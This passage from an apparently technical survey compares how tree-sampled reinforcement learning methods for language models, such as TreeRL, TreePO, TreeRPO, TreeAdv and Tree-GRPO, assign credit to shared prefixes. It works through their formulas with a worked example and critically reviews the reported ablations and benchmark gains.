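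After training on mathematics, Qwen2-7B's score on the programming test HumanEval also fell from 75.00 to 65.85 per cent, a loss of 15 of its 164 problems. DPO lowered the score to 68.32, while supervised training raised it slightly. Liao and colleagues suspect that the model forgot what it had learned about this benchmark. Scores rose by 2.75 points on another programming test and by 7 on a set of varied reasoning tasks, so the damage wasn't general. Still, the HumanEval result is a reason to include tests from other subjects when training on a narrow tree.

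### Newer ranking losses

Work since TPO has developed the ranking loss further. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted loss to align a model across languages, and *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) applies Plackett–Luce to ranked captions. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* allows for errors in the ranking, which would be useful when a language model supplies the scores.

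A more substantial change replaces the ranking with a target distribution over the list. *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) does this with human preferences. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the target from the rewards of outputs sampled during training. When the model has just sampled the outputs, each output's target probability is proportional to $\exp(R/\eta)$, where $R$ is its reward and $\eta$ sets how sharply the target favours high rewards. For the example tree with $\eta=1$, a1 gets a target of 0.48 and each failed output gets 0.17.

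This handles ties, since equal rewards get equal targets. It also gives training a stopping point, because the target is reached at a finite gap between two outputs, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows. However, Liu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues both tested an older loss that fits the model to a distribution over the list, and it did clearly worse than training on pairs. That loss set its targets differently, so these results are a reason for caution but aren't conclusive.

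The case for ranking all the branches of a reasoning tree still rests mainly on TPO's own experiments, and much of the newer work with shared prefixes uses pairs at each fork. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (2026) gives a practical reason: a pair only requires a judgement about which of two steps is better, not an accurate estimate of how good either one is. Ji and colleagues also draw a theoretical link between step-level pairs and GRPO for sibling branches with binary rewards.

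DPO is therefore a sensible baseline for a new project, using either step pairs or pairs that set the best output against each of the others. A list loss is worth using only if it beats this baseline on the same outputs.

### When a stored tree is enough

Stored trees are most useful when sampling is slow or restricted. Live websites limit how often an agent can visit and may require a login, so Chen and colleagues work entirely from recorded runs. *OffSeeker* (2026) does the same for research agents. It samples several runs per task, pairs the two best with the two worst, and trains on about 21,000 pairs without further searches.

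The stored data become less useful as training changes the model, which can quickly become less likely to generate the stored prefixes. If the average log probability of a prefix's tokens falls by 0.01, a 200-token prefix becomes about one-seventh as likely. The pairs also contribute less to the gradient as the model learns to rank them correctly. Once $\beta\Delta$ reaches 3, the factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05, and the pair contributes almost nothing.

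Labels on intermediate steps can also become wrong as the model changes, because the preference for A over B depends on how well the old model continued from each. Even if the new model can solve the problem from B, training on the stored pair still teaches it to avoid B. The preference for a1 over a2 remains valid because an answer's correctness doesn't depend on the model.

Evidence is mixed on how much it matters whether a model trains on its own outputs. *CroCo* (2026) used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model on a different model's outputs, which improved it by at most 1.7 points, with many results flat or slightly negative. Training the model on its own outputs did better in 10 of 14 settings. In TPO, however, Qwen2-7B generated the trees for all five models, yet Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-1.5B gained more over DPO than Qwen2-7B did. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also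 found that a model's own current outputs don't always work best, and points to data diversity and quality as other factors.

Repeated rounds of sampling and training often beat a single round on fixed data, but stale data may not be the only reason. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) notes that the advantage can appear even when both methods have the same preference data. It attributes this to the iterative method's separately trained preference model, which fits the data better than DPO's implicit one. This part of the advantage should largely disappear when an exact answer checker replaces the learned preference model.

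Training can also refresh its data occasionally, a compromise between reusing one stored tree and building a new tree at every step. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes generating a batch from the current model before training starts or resumes, then mixing it with older data. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* likewise refreshes its step pairs at intervals.

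A small test can show when the stored trees need replacing. It first scores the stored prefixes with the current model to measure how far their log probabilities have fallen, which takes no sampling. It then samples eight continuations from each side of about 100 step pairs and counts how often the rejected step now does better. Running the same count on the original model shows how many reversals come from sampling noise alone. If the current model produces clearly more, the labels are out of date and new trees are needed.

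## Turning final rewards into credit for each branch

When a training run grows new trees at every step, it has to turn the rewards at the leaves into an advantage for each piece of text. Several methods have special rules for this, but ordinary GRPO already gives credit to shared prefixes, and some of the rules differ from it less than they appear to.

### What GRPO already does on a tree

In the example tree, ordinary GRPO gives the tokens of A an advantage of +1.73 in one output and −0.58 in the other. The update adds the two, so A receives about +1.15 in total. B receives −0.58 twice, for a total of about −1.15.

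The same sum works for any node $s$:

$$\sum_{i\in L(s)}\frac{r_i-V(\text{root})}{\sigma}=\frac{|L(s)|\,\big(V(s)-V(\text{root})\big)}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $V(\text{root})$ is their mean. The total credit of a prefix is its value minus the root's value, multiplied by the number of leaves below the prefix. GRPO never calculates node values, but its update on a tree has the same effect as if it did.

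This is exact only if every copy of a token has the same weight. The original GRPO formula divides each output's terms by the output's length, so the copy of A in a shorter output gets more weight. If a1 is three times as long as a2, their effects on A cancel. If a1 is longer still, the update makes A less likely, even though A led to the only correct answer. A loss that weights all tokens equally avoids this problem.

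Cao, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *TreeAdv*, spread the credit over the tree explicitly. Their rule gives each piece of text the average advantage of the outputs that contain it:

$$A(s)=\frac{1}{|L(s)|}\sum_{i\in L(s)}A_i=\frac{V(s)-V(\text{root})}{\sigma}$$

In the example, A gets +0.58 in both of its copies instead of +1.73 in one and −0.58 in the other. B gets −0.58, and the four endings keep their GRPO advantages. Cao and colleagues average the advantages across copies so that text near the root, which has many leaves below it, doesn't dominate the update. But the loss still includes both copies of A, and their advantages still add up to +1.15. The loss doesn't divide by output length, so the first update on a given tree is identical to GRPO's with the same loss.

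The two rules give different updates once clipping takes effect. Suppose earlier updates have already raised the probability of a token in A beyond the upper limit of $1+\varepsilon$. Under GRPO, clipping removes the positive push from the copy in a1 but leaves the negative push from the copy in a2, so the net push on the token becomes −0.58. Under TreeAdv, both copies have positive advantages, so clipping removes both pushes and the net push is zero. This makes training a little smoother, but it's a small change to the algorithm. If TreeAdv does much better than GRPO, the more likely reason is that it samples trees.

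### Comparing a branch with its siblings

A step can be better than the tree's average but worse than its alternatives. Suppose the root has a value of 0.25, A has a value of 0.75, and A's two continuations, C and D, have values of 0.5 and 1. C is better than the average output for this prompt, so GRPO and TreeAdv raise its probability. But choosing C lowers the chance of success from 0.75 to 0.5, so a rule that compares siblings would reduce its probability.

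The gain over the root splits into two parts, where $p$ is the parent of $s$:

$$V(s)-V(\text{root})=\big[V(s)-V(p)\big]+\big[V(p)-V(\text{root})\big]$$

The second bracket is the same for all siblings. If the siblings are fair samples from the model, it has no effect on average, because the probabilities at a fork must add up to 1 and rewarding every option equally changes none of them. In a single tree it does have an effect, because the tree contains only a few of the possible continuations. The sampled continuations all gain probability from unsampled ones after a good prefix, and all lose it after a bad one. Choosing between the root and the parent as the baseline therefore mostly affects noise, with a side effect on how much the model explores.

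Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRPO*, use only the sibling comparison. Their sampler grows a tree in which each step has $N$ continuations, up to a maximum depth. The program scores the leaves, gives each parent the average reward of its children, and works back to the root. In a tree with the same number of branches at every fork, this average equals the share of correct leaves. Each set of siblings then forms a group of its own:

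$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

$R_i$ is the value of sibling $i$ and $\mu$ is the group average. With the usual standard deviation as the divisor, a1 and A would get +1, a2 and B would get −1, and b1 and b2 would get 0. Yang and colleagues replace the standard deviation because dividing by it exaggerates small differences, a problem the weighted DPO loss in TGPO also had. For example, sibling values of 0, 0, 1 and 1 give advantages of ±1, and so do values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51. With the new divisor, the second group's advantages are ±0.04.

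The new divisor also changes the scale for right-or-wrong rewards, although Yang and colleagues describe it as keeping GRPO's scale. The divisor $\mu(1-\mu)$ is the variance of such a reward, whereas GRPO divides by the square root of the variance. In the example tree, the published formula gives a1 +2, a2 −2, A +1.33 and B −1.33. The difference grows when successes are rare. If one of eight siblings succeeds, the successful sibling's advantage is 8 under this formula and 2.65 under GRPO's. An optimiser such as AdamW can compensate for a constant factor, but not for the extra weight this formula gives hard forks relative to balanced ones. Dividing by $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$ would keep GRPO's scale for these rewards and still shrink the advantages of nearly tied siblings.

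Sibling comparison has also spread to models that process images and text. *Multi-Branch Policy Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses visual and textual cues to decide where to branch, then computes each segment's advantage relative to siblings that share its prefix.

### The leave-one-out baseline

In *Branching Policy Optimization*, which forks a single backbone run of an agent, the baseline for each sibling is the average reward of the others:

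$$\hat A_k=G_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}G_j$$

$K$ is the number of siblings, including the backbone, and $G_k$ is the reward that sibling $k$ eventually earns. At the fork after A, a1 gets +1 and a2 gets −1. At the fork after B, both endings get zero. Leaving a sibling out of its own baseline makes the estimate unbiased for the action taken at the fork. This is the same as multiplying the sibling's difference from the mean of all $K$ siblings by $K/(K-1)$, which is 2 for two siblings and 1.33 for four.

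The paper also shows that this estimate has a lower variance than one from independent outputs, and that the difference is $K/(K-1)$ times the variance of the prefix values. Suppose the node values in the example are the true ones and the model starts with A or B equally often. The reward then has a variance of 0.1875, of which 0.0625 comes from the choice between A and B and 0.125 from what happens afterwards. With two siblings, the variance of the estimate is 0.25, compared with 0.375 for independent outputs. In the paper's experiments, the variance of the gradient norm was 42 per cent of GRPO's early in training and 58 per cent near the end.

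The theorem implies that later forks reduce the variance further, but siblings that split just before the final answer usually get the same reward, so this isn't a reason to fork as late as possible.

Steps before a fork need credit too. *Branching Policy Optimization* passes the advantages back along the path, with a discount:

$$\hat A(t')=\sum_{t\ge t'}\lambda^{t-t'}\hat A_t$$

The sum covers the forks on the path at or after step $t'$, and $\hat A_t$ is the path's advantage at the fork at step $t$. With the default $\lambda=0.95$, a fork ten steps after $t'$ gets 60 per cent of the weight of a fork at $t'$.

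The leave-one-out advantages at a fork always add up to zero, so the credit that siblings pass back to their shared prefix cancels. In the example, the fork after A sends back +0.95 through a1 and −0.95 through a2. If the program uses only the backbone's path, A gets +0.95 when a1 happens to be the backbone and −0.95 when a2 is, regardless of whether A was a good start. The comparison of A with B at the first fork does reflect A's quality, but it uses only the backbone's reward for A and ignores the other sibling's.

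The proof that the method is unbiased covers only actions taken at forks. For steps between forks, the expected credit is zero even when the true advantage isn't. Taken literally, the equations also give no credit to steps after the last fork on a path, because the sum is then empty.

Even so, turning propagation off lowered success by 1.8 to 2.4 points. The equations don't explain this result. The code may differ from them, or part of the gap may be chance, since the standard deviation of success rates across random seeds was 1.0 to 1.9 points. Someone building such a system could avoid the problem by crediting the prefix with its own gain in value.

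### Using both baselines

The rule in TreeRL does this. Hou and colleagues add a step's gain over the root, which they call the global advantage, to its gain over its parent, the local advantage:

$$R(s)=\frac{\big[V(s)-V(\text{root})\big]+\big[V(s)-V(p)\big]}{\sqrt{|L(s)|}}$$

For the example tree, this gives:

| Piece | Gain over root | Gain over parent | Leaves | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
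| A | +0.25 | +0.25 | 2 | +0.35 |
| a1 | +0.75 | +0.50 | 1 | +1.25 |
| a2 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 1 | −0.75 |
| B | −0.25 | −0.25 | 2 | −0.35 |
| b1, b2 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |

The sum of the two gains is twice the step's gain over the average of the root's and parent's values. Step C, discussed earlier, has gains of +0.25 and −0.25, so its credit is zero, whereas GRPO would reward it and TreeRPO would penalise it.

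A appears in two training sequences, so the update counts its credit twice. Dividing by the square root of the number of leaves partly corrects for this repetition, reducing A's total credit from +1 to +0.71. Dividing by the full number of leaves would correct for it entirely, leaving +0.5. Hou and colleagues report that removing the square root lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's average score over six benchmarks by 1.9 points. Their ablation doesn't include division by the full number of leaves.

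They also describe a more general rule that compares a step with all its ancestors, with a weight for each. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *TreePO*, use something close to an equal-weight version of it. They put each output in a series of nested groups. The first, $G_1$, contains all the outputs for the prompt, and each later group contains only those that still share the output's prefix at the next fork. The output's advantage is its average lead over these groups:

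$$\hat A_i=\frac{1}{J\,s_A}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big(r_i-\text{mean}(r_k:k\in G_j)\big)$$

$J$ is the number of groups and $s_A$ is a standard deviation that keeps the scale of the update steady. Without the scaling, a1's reward is 0.75 above the average for the whole tree and 0.5 above the average for outputs that begin with A, so its advantage is +0.625. The other advantages are −0.375 for a2 and −0.125 for b1 and b2. Each advantage is half the one TreeRL gives the same ending. Li, Gu and colleagues contrast their rule with TreeRL's parent-and-child differences, but in a tree with two levels, the advantages the two rules give the endings differ only in scale.

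They treat the prefixes differently. TreePO's formula, as written, assigns one value to all the tokens in an output, so a shared prefix's credit is the sum over its copies. The total for A is +0.25, all from the comparison with the whole tree, because the comparison between a1 and a2 adds +0.5 and −0.5, which cancel.

Li, Gu and colleagues tested several changes to the rule. One weighted each group by its size, which in the example would move the advantages to +0.667, −0.333 and −0.167, closer to ordinary GRPO. This weighting gave lower accuracy on MATH and AIME than the simple average. They suggest that it gives too much influence to large, easy groups. The 2026 conference poster *TreePO Enhancing Policy Efficacy and Inference Efficiency with Tree Modeling* makes the stronger claim that smaller groups provide the most informative credit. The comparison of weightings is consistent with that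 claim but doesn't test each group size separately.

In another test, removing the comparison with the whole tree left the training curves about the same. This is surprising, because the first segment of each output then gets no net training signal. The reason may be that the first segment mattered little, since it was at most 512 tokens of a response of up to 7,168, and models often begin by restating the problem. Removing this comparison would be risky for a task in which the opening step decides the approach.

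Outputs in the same group also need to share the same text. In one run, segments were 1,024 tokens long but new branches could start every 512 tokens, so outputs in the same group didn't always match token for token. Accuracy on AIME fell and responses became much longer.

Tree-GRPO, the agent method by Ji and colleagues, also works at two levels, normalising rewards among siblings and over all outputs for the prompt. *TRACE* (2026), a method for allocating a sampling budget, treats the credit rule as replaceable, using TreeRPO's rule for mathematics and multi-step questions, and Tree-GRPO's for function calling.

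The next table compares the total pushes in the example tree, with each rule scaled so that a1 gets +1. The TreeRPO row uses its published divisor and counts each step once, because its groups consist of steps rather than whole outputs.

| Rule | A | a1 | a2 | B | b1, b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO and TreeAdv | +0.67 | +1 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −0.33 |
| TreeRL | +0.57 | +1 | −0.60 | −0.57 | −0.20 |
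| TreePO | +0.40 | +1 | −0.60 | −0.40 | −0.20 |
| TreeRPO | +0.67 | +1 | −1 | −0.67 | 0 |

In all four rows, A gets more credit than B, and a1 gets more than a2. The rows differ most on the failed endings. GRPO penalises a2 and b1 equally, while TreeRPO penalises a2 heavily and neither penalises nor rewards b1.

### When a whole branch or a whole tree fails

When b1 and b2 both fail, a sibling rule gives each of them zero credit and assigns all the blame to B. This makes sense if B was a mistake that no ending could fix.

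But two failures don't prove that B was hopeless. If one in four endings from B would succeed, two samples would both fail 56 per cent of the time. Penalising both endings can still help, because it shifts probability towards endings the model hasn't tried. This is a crude form of exploration, since the penalty applies equally to a sensible calculation and to the slip that ruined it. In a branch where every ending succeeds, the same mechanism makes the model more likely to repeat those endings.

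TreeRPO drops a group when its highest and lowest values differ by no more than 0.1. A tied group would have zero advantage under TreeRPO's own rule anyway, so dropping it mainly makes the batch smaller. The filter also discards small but real differences between steps with many leaves below them.

The same filter hurt TreePO. When Li, Gu and colleagues discarded groups in which every output was right or every output was wrong, accuracy fell behind and responses grew longer. TreePO averages several comparisons, and a tie adds a zero that pulls the average toward zero. In the example, b1 gets −0.125 because the average includes its tie with b2. Leaving out the tie would double the penalty to −0.25. The two results don't conflict, because a tied group is safe to drop when it doesn't affect any other credit, and in TreePO it does.

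If every output in the tree fails, every node has the same value, so no choice of baseline gives a signal. TreePO discards such prompts, along with those where every output succeeds, and samples others to fill the batch.

*Branching Policy Optimization* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the share of training steps with a usable advantage rose from 71 per cent under GRPO to 94 per cent under its own method. It attributes the increase to forks with one successful and one failed sibling. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, any such fork also gives the whole group both successes and failures, so GRPO would get a signal from the same tree. The increase must therefore come mainly from sampling more mixed outcomes rather than from the sibling baseline.

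When every branch of a tree fails, getting a training signal from it requires new outputs or new information. *CATPO* (2026), which builds on TreeRPO, scores how informative each tree is, uses written critiques to repair trees that carry no signal, and gives informative trees more weight in training.

### How much accuracy improved

All five methods improved on their baselines. The table gives averages in per cent, except in the rows for *Branching Policy Optimization*, which give success rates on single benchmarks. WebShop is a simulated online shop, and ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text.

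| Method | Model | Test | Baseline | Tree method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeRL | Qwen-2.5-14B | Six benchmarks | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| TreeRL | GLM4-9B | Six benchmarks | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| TreeRL | R1-Distilled-Qwen-2.5-7B | Six benchmarks | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| TreeRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Four benchmarks | 32.6 | 35.5 |
| TreePO | Qwen2.5-7B | Five benchmarks, majority vote | 46.63 | 58.21 |
| TreeAdv | Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode | Ten benchmarks | 60.55 | 61.99 |
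| *Branching Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B | WebShop | 62.1 | 67.8 |
| *Branching Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B | ALFWorld | 60.5 | 66.4 |
| *Branching Policy Optimization* | Qwen2.5-7B | SWE-bench Verified | 24.0 | 29.8 |

The baseline for TreeRL is reinforcement learning on independent chains, and for the others it is GRPO. These gains combine the effects of the credit rule, tree sampling and, often, a larger number of outputs. Only some of the papers include tests that help separate these effects.

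Hou and colleagues compared training on 16 independent chains per prompt with training on 30 tree outputs. Both took a similar number of generated tokens, but the tree run had more text to train on. It began to outperform the chain run after about 100 training steps. On Qwen-2.5-14B, the largest gain was 5.8 points on AIME 2024, while the MATH500 score barely changed. On GLM4-9B, nearly all of the average gain came from AIME 2024 and AMC, another set of competition problems, and scores fell slightly on two of the other four benchmarks.

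In ablations on Qwen-2.5-14B, removing the gain over the parent from the credit rule lowered the score by 1.3 points, which suggests that the sibling comparison helps. But training on only 16 of the 30 tree outputs lowered the average by 3.2 points to about 41.3, no better than the 41.6 from independent chains. With equal numbers of trained outputs, then, the tree and its credit rule together gave no gain. The published ablation doesn't include a run with plain GRPO credit on the same trees, which would be the most direct test of the rule.

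Li, Gu and colleagues did include such a run. With ordinary GRPO credit, switching from independent outputs to tree sampling raised the score from 46.63 to 54.61. Adding the TreePO rule raised it to 56.88 with a fixed number of initial branches and 58.21 with a random number between two and eight. Sampling accounts for 8 of the 11.6 points, and the rule for about 2.3 to 3.6, though the larger figure may include a benefit from the extra initial branches. The contribution of sampling is also uncertain, because the results table does not include the spread over repeated runs and the GRPO baseline was volatile during training. The score is the accuracy of a majority vote over 16 answers, which is more forgiving than accuracy on one attempt.

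The comparison between TreeRPO and GRPO is very uneven. GRPO sampled eight outputs per prompt, while TreeRPO used eight branches at each of three levels, giving up to 512 leaves. If every branch and output reaches its length limit, TreeRPO generates about 24 times as many tokens, although branches that finish early reduce the difference. After 360 training steps, TreeRPO led by 2.4 to 3.5 points on each of the four benchmarks, and its answers were 18.1 per cent shorter on average. These results show that the method can train a small model well, but the extra sampling could explain the lead, so they don't show that its credit rule is better than GRPO's.

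Cao and colleagues compared TreeAdv with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that calculates its probability ratio over the whole output. Each method used 16 outputs per prompt, which TreeAdv grew as four trees. TreeAdv had higher average accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.3 to 3.1 points. This consistency is better evidence than any single difference, though the comparisons aren't independent because they share models and training data.

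In four of the 12 comparisons, training with the baseline made the model worse, so part of TreeAdv's gain over the baseline comes from avoiding that damage. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, a single test, AIME 2024, accounts for 1.26 of the 1.44 points by which TreeAdv led on average. Training with the baseline lowered the model's score on that test from 74.48 to 63.00, while training with TreeAdv raised it to 75.63.

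Cao and colleagues also claim that TreeAdv uses substantially fewer tokens, but outputs were shorter in eight comparisons and longer in four. For the 8-billion-parameter model in reasoning mode, the average output fell from 15,693 tokens to 12,073. For the 4-billion-parameter base model trained with the GRPO loss, it more than doubled, from 2,794 to 5,894, while accuracy rose by 3.1 points. TreeAdv assigns nearly the same credit as GRPO on the same tree, so most of these changes probably come from how it samples.

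*Branching Policy Optimization* has the best evidence of a reliable overall gain, because it reports three random seeds for every result. It beat GRPO by 4.8 to 5.9 points, which is several times the standard error, including in a run with Llama-3.1-8B on WebShop. (The abstract gives a range of 3.6 to 6.1 points over GRPO and another baseline, which doesn't match the results table.) It also beat VinePPO, which estimates the values of intermediate states from extra continuations, by 4.2 to 5.2 points.

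Its ablations on WebShop help to separate the gain from using a tree from the gain from choosing where to fork. With about 13 outputs per prompt, the success rate was 62.4 per cent for independent outputs, 64.5 for trees with randomly placed forks, and 67.8 for trees with forks at high-entropy steps. Branching and sibling credit together therefore added 2.1 points, somewhat less than twice the standard error, and forking at high-entropy steps added another 3.3. Forking at the lowest-entropy steps gave 60.8, worse than independent outputs. The best results came from four or eight siblings per fork, although the paper's idealised theory favours two siblings at as many forks as possible.

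### Choosing a rule

In the tests that come closest to isolating a credit rule, its measured effect is roughly one to four points, and none of these tests compares all the rules on the same trees. Plain GRPO credit on tree-sampled outputs is therefore the baseline that a special rule should beat. It needs no new advantage code, as long as the loss weights tokens equally and doesn't divide by output length. TreeRL's rule is a reasonable next step because it gives prefixes credit for their own value and still distinguishes siblings. A pure sibling rule suits trees with many continuations per fork, where a tie is more likely to mean that the endings are equally good.

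| Rule | Baseline | When siblings tie | Treatment of the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Average of all outputs for the prompt | Each gets the same advantage, usually not zero | Receives the sum of its leaves' advantages |
| TreeAdv | Average of all outputs for the prompt | Each gets the same advantage, usually not zero | Receives the average of its leaves' advantages in every copy, so the total matches GRPO until clipping |
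| TreeRL | Root and parent | Only the gain over the root remains | Receives its own gains over root and parent, divided by the square root of its leaf count |
| TreePO | Average of each nested group on the path | The comparison adds zero and softens the result | Receives the sum of its outputs' advantages |
| TreeRPO | Average of the siblings | Zero, and the program drops the group | Competes with its own siblings on average value |
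| *Branching Policy Optimization* | Average of the other siblings | Zero | Receives discounted advantages from later forks, which cancel across siblings |

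## Tree-GRPO and the claim that it performs step-level preference learning

Ji and colleagues built Tree-GRPO for agents that call tools. It scores each rollout once against its own tree and once against every rollout for the prompt. This resembles TreePO's nested groups, but the paper adds the theoretical claim that the within-tree part of the update is a form of DPO on pairs of steps. If that is right, a training run could get the benefits of step pairs from fresh data without building the pairs. Later work on search agents, such as *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), uses Tree-GRPO as a baseline.

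### Two comparisons for every rollout

A node in Tree-GRPO is one complete agent step, consisting of a thought, an action such as a search query, and the resulting observation. The sampler grows its trees as EPTree does, with $M$ initial rollouts and $N$ forks per tree in each of $L$ rounds. But it picks the forks at random from nodes other than final answers and adds only one continuation to each, for a total of $M(LN+1)$ rollouts.

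By default, $M=2$, $N=2$ and $L=1$, so each question gets two trees with three leaves each. These six rollouts use about the same budget as four independent ones, because a new branch reuses half of an existing rollout on average. Each new branch starts after an observation, so sibling branches share the same search results up to that point and differ only in what the agent does next.

The advantage of rollout $i$ is the sum of two standardised rewards:

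$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(T_i)}{\text{std}(T_i)}+\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(G)}{\text{std}(G)}$$

$R_i$ is the rollout's reward, $T_i$ is the set of rewards in its tree, and $G$ is the set of rewards for the whole prompt. In the running example, A and B now become two separate trees:

| Rollout | Reward | Within its tree | Across both trees | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then a1 | 1 | +1 | +1.73 | +2.73 |
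| A, then a2 | 0 | −1 | −0.58 | −1.58 |
| B, then b1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| B, then b2 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives the sum. If the rollouts are equally long, the two copies of A get a total of +1.15, the same as under ordinary GRPO. The within-tree terms cancel on A, so they only widen the gap between a1 and a2. If we rescale the pushes so that a1 gets +1, they are almost the same as TreePO's.

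### The proposition

Ji and colleagues consider a prefix with only two possible continuations. The winning continuation has reward 1 and probability $p$, and the losing one has reward 0 and probability $1-p$. Let $g_w=\nabla_\theta\log p$ and $g_l=\nabla_\theta\log(1-p)$ be the gradients that make each continuation more likely.

The expected reward at this prefix is $p$, so the winner's advantage is $1-p$ and the loser's is $-p$. Weighting each gradient by how often the continuation occurs and by its advantage gives the within-tree gradient:

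$$p(1-p)\,g_w-(1-p)p\,g_l=p(1-p)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

For DPO, they set $\beta=1$ and leave out the reference model. Its gradient is then

$$\sigma\big(\log(1-p)-\log p\big)(g_w-g_l)=(1-p)\,(g_w-g_l)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both updates point in the direction $g_w-g_l$, towards the winner and away from the loser, and only the weight in front differs. Ji and colleagues conclude that within-tree GRPO implicitly performs step-level preference learning.

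### What the proposition establishes

The algebra is correct, but the assumption of two continuations makes the result almost automatic. Since $g_w=\nabla p/p$ and $g_l=-\nabla p/(1-p)$, their difference is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$. The within-tree gradient is then $\nabla p$, the gradient of the success probability, which the simplest policy-gradient method already follows. The DPO gradient becomes $\nabla p/p$, or $\nabla\log p$, which is ordinary supervised training on the winning continuation. With only one probability to adjust, every method that raises the chance of success moves in the same direction, so the proposition doesn't distinguish preference learning from the other methods.

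A better argument for the claim comes from Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. They show that for any group with right-or-wrong rewards, before clipping and length weighting, the GRPO update is

$$\frac1n\sum_i\hat A_i\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i)=\frac{\sqrt{k(n-k)}}{n}\,(\bar g_+-\bar g_-)$$

Here $n$ is the number of rollouts $y_i$ in the group and $k$ is the number that are correct, with at least one correct and one incorrect. The average gradients of the correct and incorrect rollouts are $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$, and the factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. This formula allows any number of continuations and keeps the division by the standard deviation that the proposition omits.

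For tree A, the identity gives 0.5 times (the gradient of a1 minus the gradient of a2). The text of A cancels, as it does in DPO. At the start of training, DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gives the same difference multiplied by 0.05, so the two methods' first updates for this pair differ only in size.

But the identity also holds without a tree. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) prove the same correspondence between GRPO on independent rollouts and DPO, including DPO's reference model. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) also rewrites GRPO's clipped objective as a contrast between correct and incorrect outputs. In this sense the across-tree term is preference learning too. The tree adds a shared prefix, which confines the comparison to the text after the fork.

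The term "step-level" can also mislead, because each continuation in the proposition runs from the fork to the final answer, whereas the pairs in *Chain of Preference Optimization* compare single steps. If the model searches well after the fork and then misreads the result, both steps in that Tree-GRPO branch receive the same penalty.

The missing standard deviation matters little in a default tree with three leaves. A mixed result there means one success or two, and the standard deviation is 0.47 either way, so dividing by it only rescales the update. With seven leaves it varies from 0.35 to 0.49, so the division changes the relative weight of different trees.

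The division also exaggerates small differences in reward, as it does in TGPO's loss. Ji and colleagues subtract 0.2 from the reward when an output has the wrong format. If a tree has three wrong answers and one of them is also misformatted, the rewards are 0, 0 and −0.2, and the within-tree advantages are +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41. A tree with two correct answers and one wrong one, with rewards 1, 1 and 0, gets the same advantages.

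### When the weights fade

The weights determine which forks the model keeps learning from. This table gives them for three values of $p$, the chance of success at the fork:

| Update | Weight | Quantity it raises | $p=0.02$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.98$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, as in the proposition | $1-p$ | $\log p$ | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Within-tree, as in the proposition | $p(1-p)$ | $p$ | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
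| Within-tree, divided by the standard deviation | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The last row applies to large groups. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both derive the arcsine, which increases with $p$ but gives more weight to very hard and very easy prompts than $p$ does.

GRPO's weight shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1 because sibling branches then mostly get the same reward. DPO's weight in the proposition stays high at $p=0.02$ because DPO is given a winning continuation to train on, however rarely the model would have produced it.

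Restoring the reference model changes DPO's weight to $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is how much training has widened the log-probability gap between the two continuations. The weight no longer depends directly on $p$. Every pair starts with a weight of $\beta/2, including pairs from forks where the model already succeeds 98 per cent of the time, and the weight shrinks as the model learns to prefer the better continuation.

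DPO can reuse a stored pair containing a rare success for many updates, whereas within-tree GRPO gets no learning signal from a fork until it samples a success there. But GRPO stops updating on a fork once the model reliably succeeds there, while DPO may keep widening the preference margin between the stored branches.

Results from Truong and colleagues suggest that methods can share a gradient direction and still perform differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with DPO on the best and worst of four rollouts sampled from the current model. It scored 61.6 per cent on Bamboogle and 61.5 on 2Wiki, two sets of questions that require several facts. Flow-GRPO, a GRPO variant for the same kind of agent, scored 69.6 and 77.2. The DPO run used only two of its four rollouts and slightly favoured shorter ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. Still, Truong and colleagues argue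 from their theorem that DPO is the more efficient choice, but this ablation doesn't support that for whole-rollout DPO. Adding comparisons between similar steps in the two rollouts raised the scores to 76.0 on both sets, although those steps had different histories and so were not siblings.

### Results on search tasks

Ji and colleagues gave the agent a search engine as its only tool. Their single-hop questions need one supporting passage, and their multi-hop questions need facts from several. They trained the agent on these questions for 180 steps, with at most three searches per rollout. GRPO used four independent rollouts per question, as did GSPO, the variant with one probability ratio per output. Tree-GRPO used its default of six. The figures are percentages of answers that exactly match the reference, averaged over three single-hop or four multi-hop test sets.

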